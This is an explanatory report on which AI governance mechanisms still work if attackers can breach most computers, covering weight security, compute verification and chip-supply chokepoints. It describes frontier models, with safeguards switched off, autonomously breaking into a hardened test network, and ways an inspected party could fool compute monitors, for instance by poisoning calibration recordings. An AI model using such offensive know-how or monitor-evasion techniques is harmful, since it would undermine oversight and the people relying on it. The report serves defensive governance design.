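# AI governance mechanisms that remain workable if cyber offense dominates

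## What does it mean for cyber offense to dominate, and what would it break in AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties and company commitments meant to control how artificial intelligence develops. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly all of it depends on computers. For example, a developer stores a dangerous model on servers that outsiders cannot reach, a data centre logs how heavily its chips have been used, and a regulator receives the figures over the internet. If skilled attackers can get into almost any networked machine, some of the rules that depend on those machines may stop working.

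An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training on huge amounts of text and other data. The finished weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, put the size of the leading models at that time in the terabytes. Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Training and inference both need compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised AI chips. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform.

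Training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are old, but the gap explains why anyone would steal weights. A thief avoids the cost of training and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

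### A definition, and three kinds of damage

Cyber offense dominates when a capable attacker can break into most defended systems at a cost well below the value of what it gains. The definition is limited to defended systems because neglected ones have always been cheap to break into. Offense can dominate for one target and not for another, since a hundred-million-dollar operation would make no sense against a hospital but might be worthwhile against a frontier AI laboratory. Defense is still useful, because a defender can end the dominance, at least for a given target, by raising the attacker's costs close to the value of what it would gain.

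Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (records and measurements are accurate) and availability (the system runs when someone needs it). An attacker can defeat any of them, and each loss breaks a different kind of AI rule.

Some governance rules depend on keeping model weights confidential. For example, a rule might let a developer offer a model with dangerous hacking or biological capabilities only to vetted customers, through an online service that the developer monitors. This works while the developer holds the only copy of the weights. Anyone who steals them and has enough chips to run the model can use it without being vetted or monitored.

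The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. This rule depends on the integrity of the developer's own records, which supply the count. Anyone able to rewrite them could make a single run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP look like three unrelated runs of 0.9 × 10²⁵, each below the threshold. An outsider could also falsify an honest developer's records to make it appear to have broken the rule. And if hackers routinely alter logs, a dishonest developer can blame them for whatever an auditor finds.

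Failures of availability are easier to notice. If governments required AI chips to renew a licence online every month, an attacker could knock out the licensing server, and the effect would depend on what the chips do when they cannot renew. If they stop, the attacker would have shut down every law-abiding data centre, and if they keep running, the rule would go unenforced for as long as the attack lasts.

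The losses also differ in how long they last. An outage ends, and an honest party can correct a forged record if an independent record exists, but a theft of weights is permanent. According to RAND, one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

We can therefore test any proposed mechanism by asking which of the three properties it needs, whose computers have to supply that property, and what is left of the mechanism if the property is lost.

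Under the FLOP threshold, the Commission depends on the integrity of records kept by the developer, which has the strongest reason to lie. If those records become worthless, a visitor can still see a building full of chips drawing electricity. The vetted-access rule depends on the developer to keep the model confidential, which the developer wants to do but may be unable to do against a stronger attacker. If the model is stolen, the rule no longer controls access to it, though it still covers the next model. The chip licence depends on the regulator's own server, and attackers target regulators too. The third question matters most under "assume breach", the design rule that a system must still serve its purpose after an attacker has got in.

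### How well can a laboratory defend itself?

The common vocabulary for this question comes from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted attacks into five "operational capacities" by the people, time and money behind them, and described five security levels, each meant to stop attackers with the corresponding capacity.

| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the operation |
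|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-grade institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion |

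The security levels are points on a continuum, and the claim is weaker at the top level, where RAND says only that an SL5 system could plausibly withstand attack. RAND also limited the study to theft and excluded integrity and availability, so a laboratory could score well on this scale and still have logs that can't be trusted.

Laboratories are not at SL5 today; a non-profit task force is still working out what the level would require. In March the task force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), after workshops with engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief. The task force aims to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the ability to switch it on within six months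 of deciding to. Unlike RAND, it covers all three properties, for weights and also for research, software, and the data going into and out of models.

Their requirements are drastic by the standards of a software company. A laboratory develops and trains its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where chips run only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. Staff vetting has five tiers, and people work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that compromising one supplier is not enough to breach a link.

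The most interesting requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Weights are big, so a slow enough link protects them even from an intruder who has beaten every other defense. In a hypothetical example, a one-terabyte file is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it over a link that carries a million bits per second would take eight million seconds, or about three months. That gives the defenders time to notice. The limit also makes the laboratory's own work harder. It might have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training spread over several locations may be infeasible under the rule. The limit does little to protect small secrets such as a model's architecture, which, as RAND pointed out, an engineer can carry out in their head.

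Several pieces of the plan do not exist yet. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the neighbouring CPU, and chip vendors do not design against attackers with physical access to the hardware. Nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated adversary. The drafters are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a determined state. They want laboratories to start now because chip features take years to develop and buildings take years to plan.

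The timetable is tight even if all of this goes well. The drafters intend SL5 mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. On that schedule, a laboratory could have models worth stealing before SL5 security is ready to protect them.

Laboratories probably could not hold out today against the SL5 attacker in the last row of the table, even if AI had never written any attack code. But AI could give much smaller groups abilities that used to require a hundred or a thousand specialists.

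### How strong is the premise in late 2026?

The most striking evidence on price comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these networks in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat it.

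*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for intrusions. Nobody planted a way in, and each model started on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no credentials for those domains. Its only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

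GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the headline presumably refers to a fast run.

AISI attached several important conditions to the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No human or AI security team was responding, whereas a real team would have 15 hours to catch a 15-hour attack. Some Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, were off because they worked badly in the simulation. The software patches dated from before September. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

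Other differences from real life made the test harder for the models. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines found on most company networks, and AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human directing the attack could each have improved the models' results. Nobody knows whether the test was easier or harder than a real attack overall. But even if a comparable real network cost a hundred times as much to break into, the attacker would spend less than $17,000, an SL3 budget at most, on a breach that could cost the network's owner hundreds of millions.

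Tests on real software are less lopsided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%), so the newer model improved substantially but still failed most of the challenges.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is close to the definition of offense dominance, but it leaves out price. A model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule this rating out. Zero Energy looks a lot like the second condition. The first condition requires exploits in many real-world systems, which is more than AISI or Irregular has shown.

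Designers of AI rules often rely on cryptography as the one thing an intruder cannot fake. A digital signature on a log, or a chip's signed statement about the software it is running (an attestation), is supposed to stay trustworthy even on a compromised machine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were chosen by the US standards agency NIST to withstand future quantum computers.

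Outsiders cannot really tell how serious the discoveries are. The companies are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. US security agencies had said on 2 December that the discoveries affect some systems now in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency did not name the affected systems (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The specialists who spoke to Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised moving quickly to the new algorithms (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

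Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migration to the new standards up from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Companies do not usually speed up such work unless they consider the problem serious, so this decision is more informative than the adjectives used to describe the problem.

This is a serious problem for AI governance, but mechanisms that depend on signatures can fix it by moving to the new standards. Hardware is slower to change, because a manufacturer that builds an old signature check into a chip may be unable to replace it for the life of the chip. A log that carries only an old signature is weaker evidence once someone can forge that signature. It would be rash to design a monitoring device today around anything but the new algorithms.

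What defenders see in practice counts against this. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). According to the agency, the attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models. They are fast, exhaustive and persistent, but they exploit no new weaknesses, and the agency holds that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so for now they are easy to spot.

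Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because defenders cannot yet hand their systems over to it as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the flood of software patches. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents, which he attributed to flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Searching for flaws at scale also helps defenders, and the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC sharpened its tone again in *A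 major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The November finding and the December test are compatible, because they concern different attackers. The NCSC was describing the incidents that reach it, which come from people using cheap tools against organisations of every kind. That sample misses most intruders who go undetected. AISI was measuring what the best models can do with their safeguards off and no defenders responding. A government trying to steal model weights or falsify a training log would be more like the attacker in AISI's test, and it would also have people steering the model. But the cheap tools matter for AI governance too. Martin mentions that one of the frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, to which developers must report their large models under the AI Act.

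Offense dominance is a premise here, and nobody has established it as a fact. It is probably already true for a top-priority state operation against an AI laboratory. Whether it is true for smaller attackers facing a well-run network with an alert security team is an open question, and a test like AISI's with current patches and active defenders would do more to settle it than further argument. Offense dominance may also be temporary, if the wave of patching leaves fewer flaws to find. It is worth taking seriously in the meantime because rules that need secure computers would fail if attackers win. Rules that survive a break-in would work in either case, though with some extra expense and intrusion.

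## What does "assume breach" mean when it is applied to AI rules?

The phrase "assume breach" comes from people who defend office networks. Organisations used to rely on a perimeter. A firewall kept strangers out, but anyone who had logged in could move around inside fairly freely, so one stolen password could open most of the network. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide for NIST by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), compares this to an airport, where passengers and staff mix freely beyond the security checkpoint and everyone there counts as trusted.

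Zero trust controls access at each resource instead of at the edge of the network. When someone requests a file, a program called the policy engine checks who they are, what device they are using, what time it is, and whether the request fits their usual behaviour. If the engine approves, a gateway opens a connection to that file, and the next file needs a new decision. Users get only the access they need to do their work, which is called least privilege.

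*Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), the US National Security Agency's guidance for military and other critical networks, defines "assume breach" as working "with the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". The defender refuses requests by default, divides the network into segments, logs and inspects activity, and prepares to assess damage and recover. In one of the agency's examples, an intruder has taken over an employee's computer and password. The intruder gets in but can reach only what that employee could, and monitoring gives defenders a chance to notice.

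These ideas are well developed. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) keeps the principles almost unchanged and counts 91 activities an organisation should complete to reach the basic "target" level. NIST has worked with 24 collaborators on 19 example systems made from commercial products. All this work is for organisations that want to protect themselves.

The term also has a looser meaning in AI policy. The civil-society groups AI Now and EPIC co-wrote Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) as an "antidote to self-regulation". They distrust AI companies' voluntary promises, and their first principle, according to EPIC, is to enforce existing laws vigorously. A regulator could follow that principle without securing its evidence against tampering by hackers.

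### Turning network rules into AI rules

Most of the network principles have a reasonable counterpart in governance.

| Principle | On an organisation's own network | One possible design for an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A user gets only the access that the task requires | An inspector learns whether a training run passed a FLOP limit, and never sees the weights |
| Segmentation | An intruder in one part of the network cannot easily move to the rest | A regulator keeps each developer's filings on separate machines, so one break-in exposes one developer |
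| Continuous checking | The system checks each request afresh, even from a familiar user | Inspectors return at unpredictable times, and no certificate lasts for the life of a data centre |
| Logging | The owner records traffic and configuration changes, then looks for oddities | The developer deposits a digital fingerprint of each new record with outsiders, which exposes later edits |
| Several sources of information | An access decision draws on identity, device, time and behaviour | A reported FLOP total has to fit the electricity use, the chip deliveries and what staff say in interviews |
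| Recovery | Staff restore damaged systems and return to work | The rule sets out in advance how inspectors will work if their sensors or servers fail |

Zero trust also creates a weak point, because every connection on the network needs approval from the policy engine and the software that carries out its decisions. Rose and colleagues warn that an intruder who subverts these components can grant access to anything, and one who disables them can stop the whole organisation from working. A server that issues monthly licences to AI chips would have the same problem. So no single key should control the whole system that enforces an AI rule. A shutdown might require approval from several parties, each with its own equipment, and chips could store enough licences to keep running through a short outage.

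Using several sources of evidence helps only if they can fail separately. An intruder who controls a data centre's network might be able to rewrite a chip's usage log, the data centre's scheduling log and the developer's monthly report. A meter at the electricity substation would add more than a fourth log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this idea to whole inspection systems. It describes six "layers" of verification, each a set of similar methods that could in principle be enough on its own. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, while others infer what the chips are doing from outside measurements or from information people provide. A flaw in a chip's security features would defeat the layer that relies on them, but a power meter would still work.

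### The inspected party may be the attacker

The owner of an office network chooses the equipment, installs the sensors, reads the logs, and wants the sensors and logs to be accurate. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. An international AI agreement would have to do something close to that, because the computers belong to the state under inspection.

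The state being inspected may be the one attacking the system. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst of both sides. The prover, whose compliance is being checked, is a government secretly colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules. The verifier, which does the checking, is another such alliance and hopes to steal the prover's weights, code and data. Some zero trust advice then becomes dangerous. An organisation should collect as much information as it can about its own network, but a state has good reason to refuse a rival inspector that much information, so least privilege has to apply to the inspectors as well.

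*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) illustrates how an inspected party can spoil even a sensor it cannot touch. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip idled and ran a small language model. Software modeled the current pattern of this permitted work and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

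Kimpson then imagined an operator who secretly trains a model while the inspectors are making their reference recordings. The recordings that set the alarm threshold lasted about 28 minutes. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss all the training in a run where training and permitted work shared the chip. The monitor raised no alarms on honest work and still recognised ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so inspectors who tested it with a known example would have found nothing wrong. The test covered only one chip and a small model, but inspectors of larger systems probably also have to assume breach on the day they install and calibrate their equipment.

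Recovery carries over to AI even less well, because a theft of weights, unlike damage to a server, cannot be undone. Afterwards, a government can still cancel passwords and try to limit the thief's access to chips. Assume-breach design is therefore much better at keeping records trustworthy and inspections running than at protecting secrets. A rule that depends on weights staying secret also needs a plan for what to do if they are stolen.

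### Cheats who want to stay hidden

So far the attacker has been free to try anything, but a state that has signed an agreement may hold back to keep the benefits of membership. The UN (2023), in a handbook on computing with private data, sorts dishonest participants by behavior. A semi-honest participant follows the procedure but studies everything it sees. A covert one breaks the procedure and tries to hide it. A malicious one does not care who notices, so it has more options.

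The covert category comes from cryptography. Mathematicians had long known how to let people who distrust each other compute something together, even if some of them behave maliciously, but the methods were usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, looked for protection that took less computation. They argued that many companies, politicians and diplomats would cheat if they could, but could not risk the embarrassment of being caught.

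Their guarantee is about detection. Each procedure has a "deterrence factor" between 0 and 1. The honest parties must detect cheating with a probability at least equal to this factor multiplied by the probability that the strategy would succeed in cheating. The requirement scales this way because someone who cheats on only one occasion in a hundred cannot be caught on half of them. With a factor of 0.5, a strategy certain to succeed in cheating would carry at least a 50% risk of exposure, though the cheater may still get what it wanted.

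One common method is to prepare several copies of a computation, open all but one at random, and use the unopened copy for the real work. With ten copies, someone who corrupts one goes undetected only if that copy stays unopened, so the chance of detection is 90%. This takes far fewer resources than making cheating impossible.

In a proposal for monitoring devices inside data centres, Cankaya applies the argument to AI and claims that it favours the defender, because someone cheating covertly has to stay hidden every time, while inspectors need to catch them only once. Normally the attacker has the advantage, since the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success.

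How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. Ten independent checks that each catch a cheat 20% of the time will together catch it 89% of the time. If all ten use the same software, and the cheat has found a reliable way to fool that software, ten checks are no better than one. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could secretly build a replica of the monitoring system, practise on it, and use only the attacks that work, but replies that the state would still need to defeat every layer at once. This is a good reply if the layers really are different, though AI models that can develop a new attack for a few hundred dollars will make practice much cheaper. The cheat can also avoid the checks by working in a building the inspectors don't know about.

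### How much checking is enough?

Let p be the probability of detection, G the value of cheating successfully, and C the penalty on a cheat that inspectors catch. Suppose first that detection wipes out the gain. A cheat then has a 1 − p chance of gaining G and a p chance of losing C, so cheating pays only if

(1 − p)G > pC.

Random sampling can make p large with relatively few inspections. Suppose a data centre logs millions of workloads and 0.1% of them are illicit. If inspectors examine 3,000 at random, the chance that they miss every illicit one is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so detection is about 95% likely. C then needs to exceed only G/19 for the expected loss from cheating to outweigh the expected gain. The total number of workloads hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

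The penalty must be larger if the cheat keeps its gain after being caught. Aumann and Lindell remark that the law deters bank robbers less if they may keep the money after an arrest. A government that has finished training a forbidden model will probably keep a copy whatever the inspectors say. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G > pC, and at the same 95% detection rate, the penalty needed to deter it is 20 times as large as when the cheat loses its gain.

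| Illicit share of logged workloads | Chance of detection with 3,000 samples | Penalty needed if detection wipes out the gain | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly 100% | Almost nothing | Just over G |
| 0.1% | 95% | G/19 | 1.05G |
| 0.01% | 26% | 2.9G | 3.9G |

A cheat can lower its risk of being caught by hiding a smaller amount of work, as the last row shows. It then has to cheat for longer to get the same result, which gives the inspectors more chances. Ten daily audits, each with a 26% chance of catching it, have a combined chance of 95%. Sampling therefore works well for catching a long training run but poorly for catching one brief misuse of a model.

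The arithmetic also assumes that every illicit workload appears in the log and that inspectors recognise each one they sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection in the 0.1% case falls from 95% to 78%. Sampling the log cannot find a workload that the cheat has kept out of it.

The inspected party also has to commit to its records before anyone picks the sample, or it can clean up the ones inspectors ask for. It may still refuse to continue once it knows which records they want. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin describe this problem for cryptographic protocols in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, where a cheating party stops responding if it dislikes the selection. Their solution hides the selection from that party until it is too late to back out. A treaty could achieve some of this more simply by counting an unexplained refusal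 as a failed audit.

### What should happen after an alarm?

Inspectors will also raise some false alarms. If their test wrongly flags one legitimate workload in 10,000, an audit of 3,000 will produce 0.3 false alarms on average. Daily audits at one data centre would produce about 110 a year.

That error rate may be optimistic for some kinds of monitoring. Kimpson's current sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day.

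A single alarm is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose inspectors think there is a 1% chance that a rival is cheating at the 0.1% level. An honest rival will trigger at least one alarm in 26% of audits, and a cheating one in about 96%. One audit with an alarm therefore raises the chance that the rival is cheating from 1% to slightly under 4%, which is too low to justify sanctions.

A second sample is much more informative. If the inspectors check another 10,000 workloads, they should expect about one alarm from an honest rival and eleven from a cheating one. This works only when false alarms are random, as when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. If the inspection software repeatedly misjudges some unusual but legal type of workload, an honest rival will also produce a cluster of alarms. Someone therefore has to examine the flagged cases, preferably with different software.

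The two sides need to settle how this will happen before the first alarm. If every anomaly can pass as a malfunction, a covert cheat has little to fear, and if every anomaly counts as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs, and wants each investigation to end in a finding of either error or malice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a series of increasingly costly steps:

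1. The verifier asks for an explanation.
2. It investigates the particular incident.
3. It demands more intrusive checks, limited to the matter in doubt.
4. It demands a temporary pause of the computing clusters involved.
5. It imposes a partial penalty.

Each step needs a deadline. Without one, a cheating prover could spend three months answering questions while its training run finishes. The prover should also have to preserve the relevant records from the moment of the alarm, since the investigation may need them.

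Missing records are especially hard to interpret. Aumann and Lindell insist that their procedures almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a real cheat could blame an anomaly in the procedure. A participant can save its work to disk before each message and resume after a crash, so they would find it highly suspicious if the crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. That inference is fair in ordinary times, but it is weaker if outsiders can break into almost any machine, because one of them might have destroyed the disk to frame the owner or wreck the agreement. An honest party can protect itself in advance by leaving sealed copies of its records in several places under different control. Losing all of them at once would be harder to excuse.

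The verifier also has to persuade others. Damgård and colleagues point out that detecting a cheat does not by itself let an honest party convince outsiders, so they add signed records that a third party can check without trusting the accuser. An AI agreement with many members would need something similar before most of them would join in a penalty, and the signatures would have to use cryptography that has not been broken.

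### A state that does not mind being caught

The covert model depends on the cheater fearing exposure. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that a cheater may weigh the risk against the benefit, and that no one can assume it will always put avoiding detection first. A government that expects advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage might cheat even if the consequences of getting caught were severe.

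Suppose the government values success at 100 times the penalty, so that G = 100C. If detection cancels the gain, inspectors can still deter the government by raising p above 99%. In the earlier example, that takes about 4,600 samples instead of 3,000, which is little extra work. If the government keeps the gain, even certain detection will not deter it, because it gains 100C and loses only C.

Being able to deny a cheater the gain can matter more than raising the chance of detection by a few percentage points. A training run is useful to a cheater mainly once it has finished or nearly finished. If inspectors discover the run in its second week, they may be able to get it stopped before it yields most of its benefit, but discovery after the weights exist comes too late for that. Prompt detection is therefore worthwhile even if it brings more false alarms.

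A state could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors, switching off their equipment and starting training the same day. Random sampling would no longer help, because other governments would already know about the violation. The value of that warning depends on what they can do before the training run ends. If the state has enough chips to finish in three months, other governments have three months to respond, or less if the state did most of the preparation legally before leaving. A limit on how many chips each party may hold would give them more time.

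A state may also change its mind. The same government might hide a small violation in the first year of an agreement, when it has little to gain and a reputation to protect, then leave the agreement in the third year because it thinks it is close to winning. To prevent this, C would have to grow along with G, but a penalty set at the start will not grow by itself.

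## Can control of lithography and chip factories survive constant hacking?

A limit on how many AI chips a country may hold is enforceable only if other governments know where new chips come from. They mostly do, because a handful of companies own the essential machines, factories and materials. Control of these physical chokepoints should survive offense dominance better than most AI rules, because a hacker who copies the drawings of a chipmaking machine still doesn't have the machine.

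### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The leading foundry company is Taiwan's TSMC. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch that pattern into the material underneath. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies.

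A logic die does the arithmetic. The very fast supply of data it needs comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base, and TSMC does most of this work too.

Lithography has the fewest suppliers of all. The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine on the market. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, call lithography an optimal choke point in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). An EUV machine vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser to produce light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Almost every material, including glass, absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses.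 Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

The short wavelength matters because it limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. The usual formula is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA.

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nm. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These "immersion" machines have a limit of about 36 nm.

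### What would a thief still need?

Hackers who stole every file ASML has would still have to make the parts. ASML buys many of the hardest ones, including its mirrors from Zeiss and its most powerful lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The hackers could hack those companies and their suppliers too, but they could not learn how to polish a nearly perfect mirror from a drawing of one. Much of the knowledge is tacit, which means people acquire it by doing the work and seldom write it down. Engineers learn from years of working on real machines what a misaligned mirror looks like in the data, or which fault to suspect first.

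Chip factories also depend on servicing after they buy lithography machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own staff often do it on site in China. A hacker who copied the manuals would still need spare parts and people who could fit them.

Stolen files would save a rival a lot of time by letting its engineers skip approaches that ASML tried and abandoned. AI could save more time by searching the files and planning experiments, though someone would still have to build the parts and run the experiments. Stolen files help most when the product is software. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a start-up founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen trade secrets about software that helps chipmakers prepare their patterns. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in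 China had taken data about its technology. Neither theft is known to have given anyone a working EUV machine.

Recruiting people seems to have achieved more than hacking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. Shah, Dey and Peverieri describe the effort as a Chinese "Manhattan Project" in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. If they are right, a well-funded state needs years to turn a prototype into a production machine, even with experienced insiders who already have the knowledge a hacker would try to steal.

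In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, it produces 15 watts and 90% of its components are domestic. ASML's machines had reached about 250 watts by the late 2010s and printed more than 100 wafers an hour. A similar machine at 15 watts might print about ten. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that such announcements might be meant to persuade the US and its allies that export controls are pointless.

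Ahn also said that China had announced a deep ultraviolet machine years ago and that he had not yet heard of a factory using it for mass production. That comparison is now less reassuring. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. In September, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that SMIC, China's leading foundry, was testing such a machine and that Huawei was coordinating the suppliers.

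The lenses in that machine reportedly come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. So China has learned to build most of an immersion machine but may still rely on foreign lenses. The report suggests that controls on whole machines can miss their parts. A government that wants to guard this chokepoint therefore has to track lenses, including those in second-hand equipment, as well as ASML's orders.

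In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned a complete EUV machine might have reached China. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one. There is no public evidence that a machine got there. Shah and colleagues note that ASML's most advanced EUV systems are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. ASML has sold only a few hundred EUV machines, so its customers could largely settle whether one reached China by letting someone check that each machine is still where it should be, which isn't possible with a stolen file.

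### Getting by with older machines

A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which is called multi-patterning. In a simple version, the first exposure prints every second line and the next prints the lines in between. Two exposures bring the theoretical 36 nm limit of an immersion machine down to 18 nm, and four bring it to 9 nm. The extra exposures make production slower. They also waste more chips, because each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the chip.

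SMIC sold chips from a "7 nm" process (the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement of the chip) in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. SMIC has also been developing a 5 nm process, which would cost an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with as few as 20% of the dies working. A company that had to compete on price would probably give up, but Huawei, SMIC's main customer for these chips, has accepted the cost because it cannot buy from TSMC.

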